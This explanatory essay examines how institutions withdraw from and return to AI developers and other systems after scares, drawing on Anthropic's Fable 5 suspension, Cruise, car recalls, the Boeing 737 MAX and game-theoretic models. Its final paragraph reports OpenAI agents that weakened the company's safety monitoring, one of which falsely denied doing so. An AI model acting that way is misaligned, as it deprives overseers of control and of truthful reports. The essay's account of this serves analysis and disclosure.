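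The shutdown explains only part of this. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, at about a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8, and the model would probably have attracted customers even without the shutdown. DeepSeek and Google also lost share over those weeks, although neither had to withdraw a model.

Spending figures suggest Anthropic recovered within a month. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports Vercel's results for July, after Fable 5's return. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* uses payment records to estimate how many US businesses pay each developer.

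| Measure of Anthropic's position | Before the order | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic on OpenRouter | 19.1% (2–8 June) | 17.6% (23–29 June) | – |
| Share of spending through Vercel | 65% (May) | 61% | 65.1% |
| Share of US businesses paying Anthropic, from Ramp | – | 42.4% | 43.5% |

Vercel's June figure understates any drop because it includes the eleven days before the order. But Anthropic's share had also been about 61% in April, so the fall may be partly ordinary variation. Hammond (2026) reports in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. Annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

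None of these sources tracks individual companies, so new customers could have replaced some who left for good. Many customers probably never left Anthropic, since Opus 4.8 was still available. The episode was a mild test of loyalty because customers lost a product they had used for four days and could return to one they already knew.

Fable 5 itself was slower to recover. In August it accounted for only about 11% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic's products. Hammond attributes this mainly to the model's high price and to older models being good enough for most work, and less to political uncertainty. Ramp's chief economist also blamed a requirement to retain customers' data. The article attributes that requirement to the administration, but Anthropic described it in June as its own policy for catching misuse.

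Anthropic warned investors in October that similar government action could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Customers who arranged a second supplier in June will find it easier to leave next time.

### How Cruise's suspension became permanent

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and a few other US cities. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

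Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. The staff planned to play a video of the accident and let officials draw their own conclusions. Internet problems probably disrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident.

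On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits after finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. A second state agency suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, although only California had ordered it to stop. In early November it recalled the software in all 950 of its cars to correct how they responded after a collision.

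Cruise therefore had a fix within about five weeks of the accident, but its taxis did not return to service. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 it resumed driving in a few cities with people behind the wheel. GM stopped funding the taxi business on 10 December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

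Cruise's handling of the accident made the suspension much longer than the software fault alone would have. Regulators depend on a company's own test results and incident reports to judge whether a repair works. Once they believe the company has withheld something important, a software update is not enough, because they have less reason to trust the company's evidence that it works.

Delay was especially damaging because Cruise earned very little and depended on one owner, GM, to cover its losses. GM was like the defender in the earlier currency model, and once it stopped paying, the service would end even if nobody else withdrew. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, had kept its permits and was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week by late 2024, so Cruise fell further behind each month it was off the road. The suspension increased GM's expenses and reduced the return it could expect, though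 GM might eventually have given up anyway, since Cruise was losing a lot of money before the accident.

Anthropic was better placed on both counts. It kept earning money from its other models while Fable 5 was offline. The government and the company disagreed about how serious the bypass was, but both had seen Amazon's report, and government researchers could test the fix themselves.

### Why car recalls come in groups

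Cruise suffered for holding back bad news, but established car makers may be able to reduce the damage from a recall by timing its announcement. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,117 US car recalls from 1966 to 2013 and found that about 73% of them fell into 266 clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained one leading recall and 7.6 later ones.

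Share prices fell more after recalls that started a cluster than after those that followed, with a difference of as much as 67%. The companies that went first also lost more the longer it had been since the previous cluster. A company that has found a defect therefore has a reason to wait for another to announce a recall first. US rules require car makers to report a safety defect within five working days of establishing it, but companies have some control over when their investigations reach that point.

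Suppose, for illustration, that a carmaker loses 5 if it announces a recall first, 3 if it follows another company, and 15 if an outsider exposes the defect before any company acts. Waiting then costs less on average as long as the chance of exposure is below about 17%. If every carmaker reasons this way, drivers may keep using faulty cars until an accident or an investigation forces one company to announce a recall, and several others then follow within weeks.

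The clusters alone do not prove that companies wait. Recalls came about every 4.5 days within a typical cluster, compared with every 5.6 days over the whole period. That is a modest difference, and randomly timed recalls would sometimes bunch together too. Recalls may also cluster because companies share a faulty supplier or check their own cars after a rival's announcement. The gap in share-price losses is better evidence of an incentive to wait, although it does not show how many companies act on it.

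If AI developers respond to the same incentive, a sudden series of recalls could reflect problems they had known about for some time. An institution that concluded from the recalls that AI systems had just become less safe would be overreacting. Unlike car makers, developers of hosted models can also often repair a fault without announcing it, though outside testers make silence riskier. Amazon told both Anthropic and the government about Fable 5's weakness within days of its release, so Anthropic had no chance to wait for a rival to disclose a similar one.

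## How a system survives a scare, and how trust returns

The threshold model describes a single round of decisions. Institutions that stay through one scare can still leave in the next, and by then they know the system survived the first, which changes what they expect one another to do.

### Why surviving one wave discourages the next

Angeletos and colleagues let their game of regime change run for many rounds. In each round, every institution receives new private evidence about the system's strength and decides again whether to stay. Institutions cannot see how many left in earlier rounds, only that the system is still running. The system's strength never changes, and the game ends if the system collapses.

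The first round works like the single-round game. In the earlier example, where *c* is 0.3, private evidence is typically off by 0.25, and good public news indicates a strength of 1 with a precision of 4, every system weaker than about 0.56 collapses.

If the system survives, every institution knows that the system's strength is above 0.56. None can still believe that it might fail even if everyone stayed, and the chain of reasoning behind a run starts from that belief. A second wave would require the institution at the cutoff to see at least a 30% chance of collapse. With the weakest systems ruled out, that institution now sees a smaller chance, so everyone stays in the next round.

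This reassurance gradually weakens as institutions gather new private evidence. An institution with accurate evidence that the strength is about 0.65 would already have ruled out anything below 0.56, so it learns little from the system's survival. It also relies less on the good public news that kept the first wave small.

Suppose each round brings private evidence as accurate as the first round's. Solving the model's equations with these numbers shows that no second wave is possible before round 16. By then the typical error in an institution's accumulated evidence has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.06, and a wave could bring down every system with a strength below 0.66.

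For example, a system of strength 0.6 collapses if 60% of institutions leave. In the first round 49% leave, so it survives. Nobody leaves for the next fourteen rounds. In round 16, 91% may leave at once, and the system collapses although it is as strong as it was at the start.

The second wave could come in round 16, in round 40 or never, because staying is still a consistent choice if everyone expects others to stay. Angeletos and colleagues call the two kinds of period tranquility and distress, and a small improvement in private evidence is enough to move the system from one to the other.

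An observer who knew the system's exact strength could therefore predict some outcomes but not when they would happen. In the example, systems weaker than 0.56 fall in the first round, and those stronger than 0.70 survive every wave. Between these values, whether a system survives depends on what institutions come to expect.

Surviving a severe scare reassures people for longer than surviving a mild one. If the public news had been very bad at the start, the first wave would have brought down every system with a strength below 0.94. Any survivor would then be too strong for a later wave to succeed, so nobody would start one. By this reasoning, Anthropic's survival of the federal ban in February 2026 is fairly weak evidence of its strength, because federal agencies were a small part of its business.

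Angeletos and colleagues also show how a quiet period can end early. Bad enough public news makes another wave possible at any time, and a real weakening of the system can make one unavoidable. If institutions can see how many others left, learning that the system barely survived may alarm them more than its survival reassures them, and a second wave can follow immediately.

Making it harder to leave may only postpone a wave of withdrawals. In the example, raising *c* from 0.30 to 0.31 after the first round would rule out a wave in round 16, but ruling one out permanently would take a *c* of about 0.44, because institutions become better informed with every round.

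The model assumes that every round begins with all the institutions back in place. This fits AI poorly, because a customer that has moved to a rival may stay there. A developer could survive the first wave but enter the second weaker than the model assumes, with less income and fewer users.

### What a costly defence reveals

A developer can also respond to a scare by publishing an account of the incident, adding safeguards or pausing a product. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) studies what such defensive measures reveal when the defender knows its own strength and everyone else has only rough evidence of it.

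In their model, the defender first decides whether to take a measure that makes leaving less attractive, at some loss to itself. The others see this choice, consult their own evidence and then decide whether to leave. Survival is worth more to a stronger defender, and worth less as more of the others leave.

Only a developer of middling strength has reason to pay for a defence, as with the secret defender of a currency described earlier. Here, though, the institutions can see the developer pay, so they learn that it is neither very weak nor very strong, and they can react to that in several ways.

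The table gives four possible reactions when *c* is 0.3 and private evidence is off by up to 0.25, with every error in that range equally likely. Costs are on the same scale as strength.

| How institutions react to a defence | Developers that pay for one | Systems that collapse |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | None | Weaker than 0.70 |
| They stay if it costs at least 0.2 | Strength 0.20 to 0.56 | Weaker than 0.20 |
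| They stay if it costs at least 0.5 | Strength 0.50 to 0.64 | Weaker than 0.50 |
| They take it as a sign of weakness and leave | None | Weaker than 0.70 |

The expectations in each row are self-fulfilling. If institutions ignore defences, no developer wastes money on one, so institutions have nothing to learn from defences. If institutions expect a defence costing 0.5, a developer that spends only 0.2 gains nothing. The same system, with strength 0.4, survives in the second row and collapses in the other three.

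Without this signalling effect, the game would have a single threshold. The 2006 paper shows that several outcomes remain possible even if each institution sees the defence slightly differently. Lukyanov and Yosifov found several equilibria with a hidden defender, so secrecy does not reliably avoid the problem either.

Some predictions hold in all these equilibria. An early version of the paper, *Coordination and Policy Traps*, concludes that only moderately strong defenders mount a costly defence, and that collapse becomes less likely as strength rises. But the first prediction depends on survival being worth little to a weak defender. The 2006 paper finds that if survival is worth the same to all defenders, the weakest ones that can still be saved also mount a costly defence. This may describe AI developers better, since a struggling company with one product would lose everything if it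 collapsed. A costly defence would then show only that the developer could still be saved.

A larger defence is not necessarily more reassuring. In the model in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025), when observers expect a larger defence, the defenders that mount it are worse off. Those strong enough to do without it can benefit because fewer others attack them, but only if private evidence is very vague. With *c* at 0.3, errors in that evidence would have to reach about 1.17 on a scale where the strengths that matter run from 0 to 1.

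These models suggest asking what an AI developer gives up or risks by its response, and whether a developer in serious trouble could do the same. A promise to take safety seriously reveals nothing, because any developer can make one without giving anything up. Pausing a product loses revenue, and publishing an incident report invites questions from regulators and customers, so these responses reveal more. Institutions may still disagree about what they mean. One regulator may read a detailed incident report as a sign of honesty, while another may read it as a sign that worse problems remain.

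Added safeguards can also repair the fault, as Fable 5's new classifier did. Officials could test the classifier directly instead of inferring anything from the company's willingness to pay. In the 2006 model, a defence can work even if it repairs nothing, so its effect depends much more on how people interpret it.

Cruise's nationwide halt was costly but did not restore confidence, probably because regulators already believed the company had misled them. The model leaves out this kind of problem because everyone in it can see what the defender has done.

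Developers could respond more easily if they knew in advance what institutions would consider enough. This is one argument for Anthropic's proposed severity scale for bypasses.

### Whether public trust recovers from a controversy

The public also forms opinions about AI, often with little idea of how many other people a system can lose before it fails. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models how trust in AI used by public bodies interacts with controversies about it. People in the model respond to one another and to the news, without trying to predict a collapse.

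The first equation calculates a person's trust in the next period from the current trust of the people who influence them and their own original level of trust, with a reduction for the controversy they perceive. People differ in how much weight they give to others' trust relative to their own original level.

The second equation describes how much controversy people perceive in the next period. It starts from a constant background level and adds the remembered effect of earlier controversies, which fades over time. Past controversy also generates new controversy, for example when one scandal leads journalists to look for others. Higher trust slightly increases perceived controversy, on the theory that failures attract more attention when people rely on a system. Lai and colleagues present that last link as a modelling choice, not a measured effect.

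Trust recovers from a shock if the spectral radius, the factor by which a disturbance eventually shrinks or grows each period, is below 1. When the links between trust and controversy are weak, the spectral radius is close to the share of the memory that survives each period plus the strength with which controversy generates more controversy.

In the main simulation, half of the memory survives each period and the second quantity is 0.4, so the sum is 0.9. A disturbance then shrinks by about a tenth each period and loses half its size after six or seven periods. If the second quantity rises to 0.49, losing half takes about 69 periods. Above roughly 0.50, the disturbance grows.

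This calculation does not include people's original level of trust, so a society with high trust can be fragile if each controversy leads to many more and people remember them for a long time, while one with low trust can be stable if controversies fade quickly. In the second case, trust recovers only to its earlier low level.

Reducing the background level of controversy, perhaps by preventing minor incidents, raises the level at which trust settles but does not speed up recovery from the next scandal. Faster recovery requires a change in how controversies spread or how long they last. Dealing fully with one complaint before it prompts others might help, though the model does not include any specific remedy.

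The structure of the social network mattered less for recovery. In simulations of ten people, splitting them into two groups that rarely listened to each other left the groups' average trust about 0.11 apart on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.01 in a random network. Shocks stopped fading at nearly the same point in both networks. Lai and colleagues show that this holds only when memory and repeated controversy dominate the other effects.

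The baseline model describes recovery from shocks but cannot represent a shock that tips a society permanently into distrust. If the spectral radius is below 1, the effects of even a huge scandal eventually fade, because the scandal does not change the rules governing trust and controversy. The equations are linear, so they also have no threshold of distrust beyond which trust is hard to regain. Lai and colleagues did not fit the model to data, so a period could be a day or a year.

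They also warn that recovered trust may be undeserved. Controversy can fade because someone repaired the harm, or because the people affected gave up complaining.

### Why trust may not return the way it left

A model of AI in health care shows how a temporary scare could have permanent effects. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) examines why hospitals often gain little from the AI tools they install. One such tool listens to consultations and writes the notes. A doctor can refuse it, use it only to save typing, or reorganise appointments around it and see more patients. Reorganising is worthwhile only if enough colleagues do it too, because otherwise the booking system and support staff keep to the old schedule.

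Suppose, with invented numbers, that limited use of the tool gives a doctor a benefit of 3 and a burden of 1, for a net gain of 2. Reorganising gives a benefit of 2 and a burden of 5, for a net loss of 3. Once at least half the clinic's doctors have reorganised, the benefit of doing so rises by 8, which turns the net loss into a net gain of 5.

Doctors in the model copy colleagues who are doing better. If 40% have reorganised, those doctors see that limited users are better off and go back to limited use. If 60% have reorganised, the rest reorganise too. The clinic therefore ends up with either everyone or nobody reorganised, and in either state no doctor gains by changing alone.

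Suppose all the doctors have reorganised, and then a scare about the software drives some of them back to limited use. If 30% go back, they reorganise again once the scare is over, because that still works better for them. If 60% go back, the remaining 40% soon join them, even if the scare turns out to be a false alarm. After that, doctors who reorganise again one at a time are worse off, and the clinic recovers only if about half of them do so together.

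In Ercole's model, one effect makes a second attempt easier. Reorganising gets easier while enough doctors are doing it, and it does not get harder again if they stop. A clinic that once used the tool fully therefore faces a lower barrier than one that never did.

Broken promises have the opposite effect. Trust in this model means the doctors' belief that the hospital will share the gains with them, not their confidence in the software. If they come to expect a share of 4 instead of 8, reorganising brings a net gain of only 1 even if everyone does it, so they all prefer limited use. The gains then never appear, and the hospital cannot show that it would have shared them. Ercole suggests writing the share into a contract that doctors can check. Repeated attempts help only if the cost of reorganising falls fast enough to outweigh the loss of trust after each failure.

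The model is most relevant to AI systems whose value depends on joint use, such as one that coordinates referrals among hospitals. A company that uses a chatbot for its own work hardly depends on what other customers do, so it can return as soon as it is satisfied with the repair. This may help explain why Anthropic's share of spending recovered within weeks of Fable 5's return. Ercole did not estimate the model from data, so the tipping point in any real hospital is unknown.

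### How long withdrawals have lasted

The table compares the main episodes from the earlier sections. Time to return is the time from the first withdrawal to the restoration of access, except for DeepSeek, where it starts from South Korea's own suspension.

| Episode | From first to last withdrawal | Time to return | Condition of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | One order | 28 days | Age check, more information for users, and a form to object to use of their data |
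| Cruise, 2023 | 2 days | Driverless service never resumed | Convincing regulators that the cars were safe and the company's reports complete |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | About 5 months, from Italy to the Czech Republic | About 10 weeks in South Korea, the only known return by January 2026 | In South Korea, a revised privacy policy |
| Grok, January 2026 | About a week | About 3 weeks for the last of three countries | Assurances about safeguards |
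| Claude in the US government, 2026 | 3 days for the main civilian agencies | About 4 weeks or more at GSA; the Pentagon's exclusion still stands | At GSA, a court order; at the Pentagon, dropping limits on military use |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | One order | 19 days | A safeguard against the reported bypass, and closer cooperation with the government |

Systems seem to return sooner when the conditions for their return are easy to check. Anyone can check whether a website asks for a user's age or whether a chatbot still undresses people in photographs, and ChatGPT and Grok were back within a month. Cruise had to show that it was no longer hiding anything, which is much harder to verify, and it never returned.

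Fable 5 fits this pattern less well. According to Anthropic, the order that removed it gave no specific details of the government's concern, so the company had no clear condition to meet until one emerged during the talks. A clear condition from the start might have shortened the dispute, but officials would still have worried about the suspected Chinese access to Mythos.

A checkable condition probably helps only when the developer is both able and willing to meet it. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of Claude. Both sides understood the condition and could easily check it, but Anthropic refused, and the exclusion has lasted more than nine months. DeepSeek faces a similar difficulty in countries that object to Chinese laws on cooperation with the intelligence services. The objection is clear, but the company cannot change those laws.

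Six episodes are too few to separate these explanations, and the causes overlap. Faults that are easy to describe are often easy to repair, so a quick return may be due more to a simple fault than to a clear condition for returning. The authorities also had different powers, and GSA restored Anthropic's status because of a court order, not because Anthropic had changed anything.

None of the six episodes was a run, either. In most, one authority or a few had withdrawn permission and could restore it with another decision. After a run, many institutions would each have to decide whether to return before knowing what the others would do, and none of these episodes shows how long that would take.

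## Whether sudden withdrawal disciplines developers or weakens oversight

A developer whose customers can leave overnight has a reason to keep its promises to them. Some economists therefore see the threat of a run as useful, and in models of AI governance, users who are quick to withdraw their trust can also keep regulators honest. Other researchers find that runs harm careful institutions as well as careless ones, and that an overseer that fears a run may hide what it knows.

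### How the threat of a run can enforce promises

Charles Calomiris and Charles Kahn argued in 1991 that banks offer deposits repayable on demand because a banker might otherwise waste or steal the money. Checking on a banker takes effort, and depositors who could not act on what they found would have little reason to check. If they can withdraw at once, whoever discovers a problem first is first in the queue and gets paid in full. Depositors who never check may benefit too, because the early withdrawals can close the bank before the banker does more damage.

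Diamond and Rajan (2001), in *Liquidity Risk, Liquidity Creation, and Financial Fragility*, argue that the risk of a run can also discipline bankers. Suppose a loan is worth 100 if the banker who made it collects it, but only 60 if anyone else does. If the banker owed 90 to a single investor, he could threaten to stop collecting the loan, and the investor might settle for a little over 60. If the banker owed the 90 to many small depositors, they would rush to withdraw at the first hint of such a threat, and he would lose the business. The banker's promise to repay is believable because the depositors can't coordinate on a compromise. Diamond and Rajan therefore warn that policies meant to stabilise banks may make them less useful.

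An AI developer's promise to maintain safeguards could gain credibility in the same way. The developer might persuade one large customer to accept weaker monitoring in return for a discount, but it can't negotiate with thousands of customers who would leave as soon as they heard of it.

The argument about checking applies less well to AI. An AI customer gains little by leaving first, since there is no limited pool of money that could run out. If a customer pays for a thorough test, competitors may also learn the result for free. Most customers will therefore rely on evaluators, regulators and the press to do the checking.

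### Users who watch the regulator

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models what happens when regulators also act in their own interest. Users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers whether to build it safely, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. Members of each group copy their most successful peers. In the main example, adoption gives the developer and the regulator a payoff of 4 each, and the user 4 if the system is safe. Building safely reduces a developer's payoff by 0.5, enforcing the rules reduces a regulator's by 0.5, and being caught building unsafely reduces a developer's by 1.5.

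In the basic version of the model, a regulator receives a payoff of 4 whether or not it enforces anything, so it does better by not enforcing. Developers then stop paying for safety. Users keep using unsafe systems if they still get some benefit from them, and otherwise stop using AI. Raising the fine has no effect because the regulator never imposes it.

Giving regulators a bonus for catching unsafe developers can make enforcement worthwhile, but it may create a cycle. Enforcement pushes developers to comply, and regulators then earn no bonuses because there is nobody to catch. They stop enforcing, and developers return to unsafe practices.

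The outcome is better if users can see regulators' records and adopt a system only when its regulator does its job. Suppose a share *x* of users behave this way and the rest avoid AI altogether. When developers comply, enforcement adds 4*x* to a regulator's payoff and subtracts 0.5, so regulators benefit from enforcing if *x* is above an eighth. When all regulators enforce, developers benefit from safety if 1.5*x* exceeds 0.5, which means *x* must be above a third.

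This result depends on the cost of enforcement. If that cost rises to 5, more than the 4 a regulator can earn from adoption, regulators have no lasting reason to enforce. Users who insist on good regulation then go without AI, even where an unsafe system would have given them some benefit.

### Users who check for themselves

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, define trust as checking less often. In their model, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds, and the developer's payoff is again 4 for each round in which the user uses the system. Some users never check. Others check and stop using the system once they see it behave unsafely, and some of these users check less often after three good rounds.

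Suppose safety costs the developer 0.5 a round and the fine for an unsafe system is 0.1. With a user who never checks, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round and a safe one 3.5. With a user who checks and leaves after the first bad round, the unsafe developer averages 0.39 a round. If everyone adopts at first, the developer therefore earns more by being safe as long as more than about 11% of users check.

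But that 11% bears the burden of checking that protects everyone else. Users who notice that blind trust avoids this burden will copy it, and the group of checkers may shrink until developers gain from cutting corners again. In the simulations, developers all built safe systems when checking reduced users' payoffs only slightly. When it reduced them by 0.5 a round, safety and checking rose and fell in cycles. When it reduced them by 1, blind trust spread, developers exploited it, and most users gave up on AI.

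Bashir and colleagues find three simple long-run outcomes.

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Unsafe systems that nobody uses | Unsafe AI does users more harm than good |
| Unsafe systems in wide use | Unsafe AI still benefits users, and the fine is below the cost of safety |
| Safe systems in wide use | The fine exceeds the cost of safety |

A heavy fine does not guarantee a good outcome, because the conditions for the top and bottom rows can hold at once. Users and developers are more likely to end up in the bottom row when checking is affordable. The model probably understates the need for checking, because in it an unsafe developer pays the fine whether or not anyone has checked, while a real authority has to find the violation first.

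People may not respond to a regulator's record as these models assume, and language models do not. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had AI agents play the game that Alalawi and colleagues designed. In single-round games, agents based on GPT-4o became more trusting when they could make trust depend on the regulator's reputation. But agents based on Mistral Large stopped trusting, and developers and regulators both cut corners.

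Both evolutionary models show the value of being able to leave a system based on one's own evidence or a regulator's record, but neither is evidence that runs themselves are valuable. In the models, a user's benefit from a system never depends on how many others use it, so nobody leaves for fear that others will. Users can have the ability to leave without any danger of a rush.

### Why runs punish the careful along with the careless

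Bank owners have a reason to continue a bad project because they gain if it succeeds, while their creditors bear most of the loss if it fails. Short-term creditors can stop them by refusing to renew their loans. *Rollover Risk as Market Discipline* (Eisenbach, 2013) models this as a global game. If each bank's risks are unrelated to the others', a bank can choose an amount of short-term debt that makes creditors refuse to renew exactly when its project is no longer worth continuing.

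The method fails when many banks hold similar assets. Suppose a project will pay 1.5 if it succeeds, and the bank could sell its assets for 0.9 in a good year or 0.6 in a bad one. The bank should abandon the project if the chance of success is below 60% in the good year or below 40% in the bad year. But creditors leave sooner in the bad year, because they know that fewer withdrawals would make the bank fail. Their withdrawals force more sales, which lowers prices further and makes other banks' creditors nervous too. In the good year, high prices make creditors too relaxed to stop projects that should end.

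Eisenbach cites the financial crisis of 2007–09, when lenders stopped funding securities backed by student loans as well as those backed by mortgages. An issuer of sound student loans could have done little to avoid losing its funding.

AI customers don't force a developer to sell assets, so this feedback would work mainly through investors and lenders who finance several developers. But news about AI in general could have a similar effect by changing what institutions believe about every developer at once. Insurers' exclusions for generative AI already give developers little reason to compete on safety, because customers usually face the same exclusion even if they choose a safer chatbot.

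### Why an overseer may keep quiet about a failure

When a body withdraws one approval, people may doubt all the others it has granted. Morrison and White (2013) show in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* how this can lead even a public-spirited bank regulator to tolerate a failing bank. Their reasoning fits any body that approves things other people cannot easily judge, including an AI evaluator or licensing authority. The AI version below uses invented numbers.

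An evaluator is either good or poor, and nobody, including the evaluator, knows which. About 90% of the systems a good evaluator approves are safe, compared with 50% for a poor one. Users think there is a 75% chance that the evaluator is good, so they put the chance that an approved system is safe at 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%.

A safe system is worth 2 to society, but its users get only 1 of that and the developer gets the rest. Users of an unsafe system lose 3. Users therefore want at least a 75% chance that a system is safe, while society gains from its use whenever that chance is above 60%.

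Now the evaluator discovers that one of the systems it approved is unsafe. Suppose that good and poor evaluators are equally likely to discover such a mistake once they have made it. If the evaluator announces the mistake, users will reason that poor evaluators approve five times as many unsafe systems as good evaluators do. The chance that this evaluator is good drops from 75% to 37.5%, and the chance that any other system it approved is safe drops from 80% to 65%. Users abandon all of those systems, although the systems have not changed and society would gain if users kept using them.

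If the evaluator keeps quiet, the unsafe system stays in use and society loses 3. But each of the other systems has a 65% chance of being safe, so its expected value to society is 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 3 = 0.25. If the evaluator has approved 20 others of the same size, they are worth 5 in total, which is more than 3, and an evaluator that cares only about the public good will say nothing. If it has approved only ten, they are worth 2.5, which is less than 3, and it will withdraw its approval of the faulty system.

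The faulty system may then fail in public. Suppose half of unsafe systems and a fifth of safe ones do. A public failure is weaker evidence against the evaluator than a confession, because safe systems sometimes fail too. Users would still put the chance that another approved system is safe at about 77%, so they would not withdraw.

How tempting silence is depends on the evaluator's reputation at the start.

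| Users' confidence that the evaluator is good | After an admitted mistake | After a public failure | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 89% | Users stay | Users stay | Admits the mistake |
| 72–89% | Users leave | Users stay | Keeps quiet if the faulty system does little enough harm |
| 63–72% | Users leave | Users leave | Keeps quiet only if the harm is smaller still, and hopes for no failure |
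| Below 63% | – | – | Has no users to lose |

Morrison and White think British banking illustrates the benefit of secrecy. Depositors ran on Northern Rock in September 2007 when the Bank of England announced emergency support for it. Two larger banks, HBOS and RBS, later received secret loans and had no run. The comparison suggests publicity can do harm, but the banks differed in other ways, and one politician called the secrecy a "shocking cover-up" when the loans became public.

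Secrecy also makes users warier from the beginning, because they expect the evaluator to hide its mistakes. Suppose an evaluator keeps testing systems after approval, finds half of the unsafe ones before they do harm, and always withdraws them. Users then need only a 60% chance of safety instead of 75%. In the example, they would stay after the first admitted mistake, when the chance is 65%, but leave after a second, which would lower it to 54%. Morrison and White conclude that an overseer with a weak reputation must be open to attract any users, while one with a middling reputation may do more good with some discretion. For an overseer with a very strong reputation, the choice makes no difference.

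An admission can instead improve an evaluator's reputation if good evaluators are much better than poor ones at finding their own mistakes. In the example, this happens once good evaluators are more than five times as likely to find a given fault. If good evaluators find 90% of faults and poor ones find 10%, an admission raises users' confidence from 75% to 84%. The two views of regulation differ on a similar point. Alalawi and colleagues treat enforcement as a sign of a good regulator, while for Morrison and White it is usually a sign that the regulator should never have granted the licence.

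The strongest reason to doubt the argument for secrecy is that it assumes an overseer with no selfish motives. Morrison and White contrast their model with one by Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor, in which a regulator tolerates failing banks to protect its own career, and the public always loses. Outsiders who discover that an overseer stayed silent will find it hard to tell whether it was protecting the public or itself. Secrecy is also less likely to work for AI than for banks, because outside researchers can test many deployed systems themselves. And an unsafe AI system could do far more harm than a bad loan. If so, even the evaluator in the example should speak up.

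Morrison and White add that regulators may be most lenient with the banks they have supervised longest, whose failure would reflect worst on them. An AI evaluator might likewise find it hardest to fail a developer whose models it has approved for years. Morrison and White suggest giving the power to close a bank to a separate agency that has no stake in the original licence.

### How regulators stopped deferring on the Boeing 737 MAX

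Before 2019, aviation authorities around the world largely relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to judge whether American aircraft were safe. Two crashes of a new Boeing model, the 737 MAX, ended much of that reliance.

A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Investigators later found that in both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor had led an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly.

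| Date in March 2019 | What authorities did |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft. The FAA told other countries that it was airworthy. |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and others banned it, followed by the EU's aviation safety agency. The FAA said it had no basis for a grounding. |
| 13 March | Canada banned it, citing satellite data that suggested similarities between the two flights. The United States grounded it a few hours later. |

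The United States was the last major country to ground the MAX. On 12 March the FAA said that no other authority had given it data that would justify a grounding, and most of the early bans do seem to have rested on the public knowledge that two new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off within five months of each other. Copying probably played some part, because an authority that still allowed the MAX after its neighbours had banned it would have faced severe blame for a third crash. The FAA and Canada both cited new evidence when they changed their minds.

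In the model with one large player, a well-informed institution that openly stays should keep the others from withdrawing. The FAA knew more about the Boeing 737 MAX than any foreign regulator, yet its public support for the plane did not stop foreign regulators from grounding it. They may have thought the FAA was too close to Boeing, since it had delegated much of the certification work to the company.

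The FAA had also tolerated a known risk. After the Lion Air crash, it estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to the problem. The public learned of the estimate from a congressional hearing in December 2019. Letting the MAX fly was forbearance, but there is no good evidence that the FAA was protecting its reputation in the way Morrison and White describe. It may have believed that the reminder would be enough until the software was ready.

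Their model only partly fits what happened next. Regulators lost confidence in the FAA's judgment. They did not ground the many other aircraft it had certified, but they began to check more themselves. The European agency told the FAA in April 2019 that it would approve Boeing's changes itself and carry out a wider review of the design. Its pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA lifted its ban on 18 November 2020, and the European agency waited until 27 January 2021. It has since examined new American aircraft more closely instead of largely accepting the FAA's findings.

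The European agency could respond this way because it employs engineers and test pilots who can assess an aircraft. Few AI regulators could quickly replace a discredited evaluator's work with their own. The rest would have to choose between continuing to trust the evaluator and withdrawing from everything it had approved, the same choice users face in Morrison and White's model.

### Whether fear of a rush discourages disclosure

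Developers often learn about their systems' failures before anyone else. Suppose a developer that discloses an incident loses 2 from bad publicity and faces a 5% chance of a rush in which it would lose another 100, for an expected loss of 7. If it hides the incident, it faces a 20% chance of being exposed and losing 30, for an expected loss of 6. The developer therefore hides the incident, but it would disclose if no rush were possible, because it would then lose only 2. Carmakers have a milder version of the same incentive, because their shares fall further when they are the first to announce a recall.

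OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best available test. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two more recent cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

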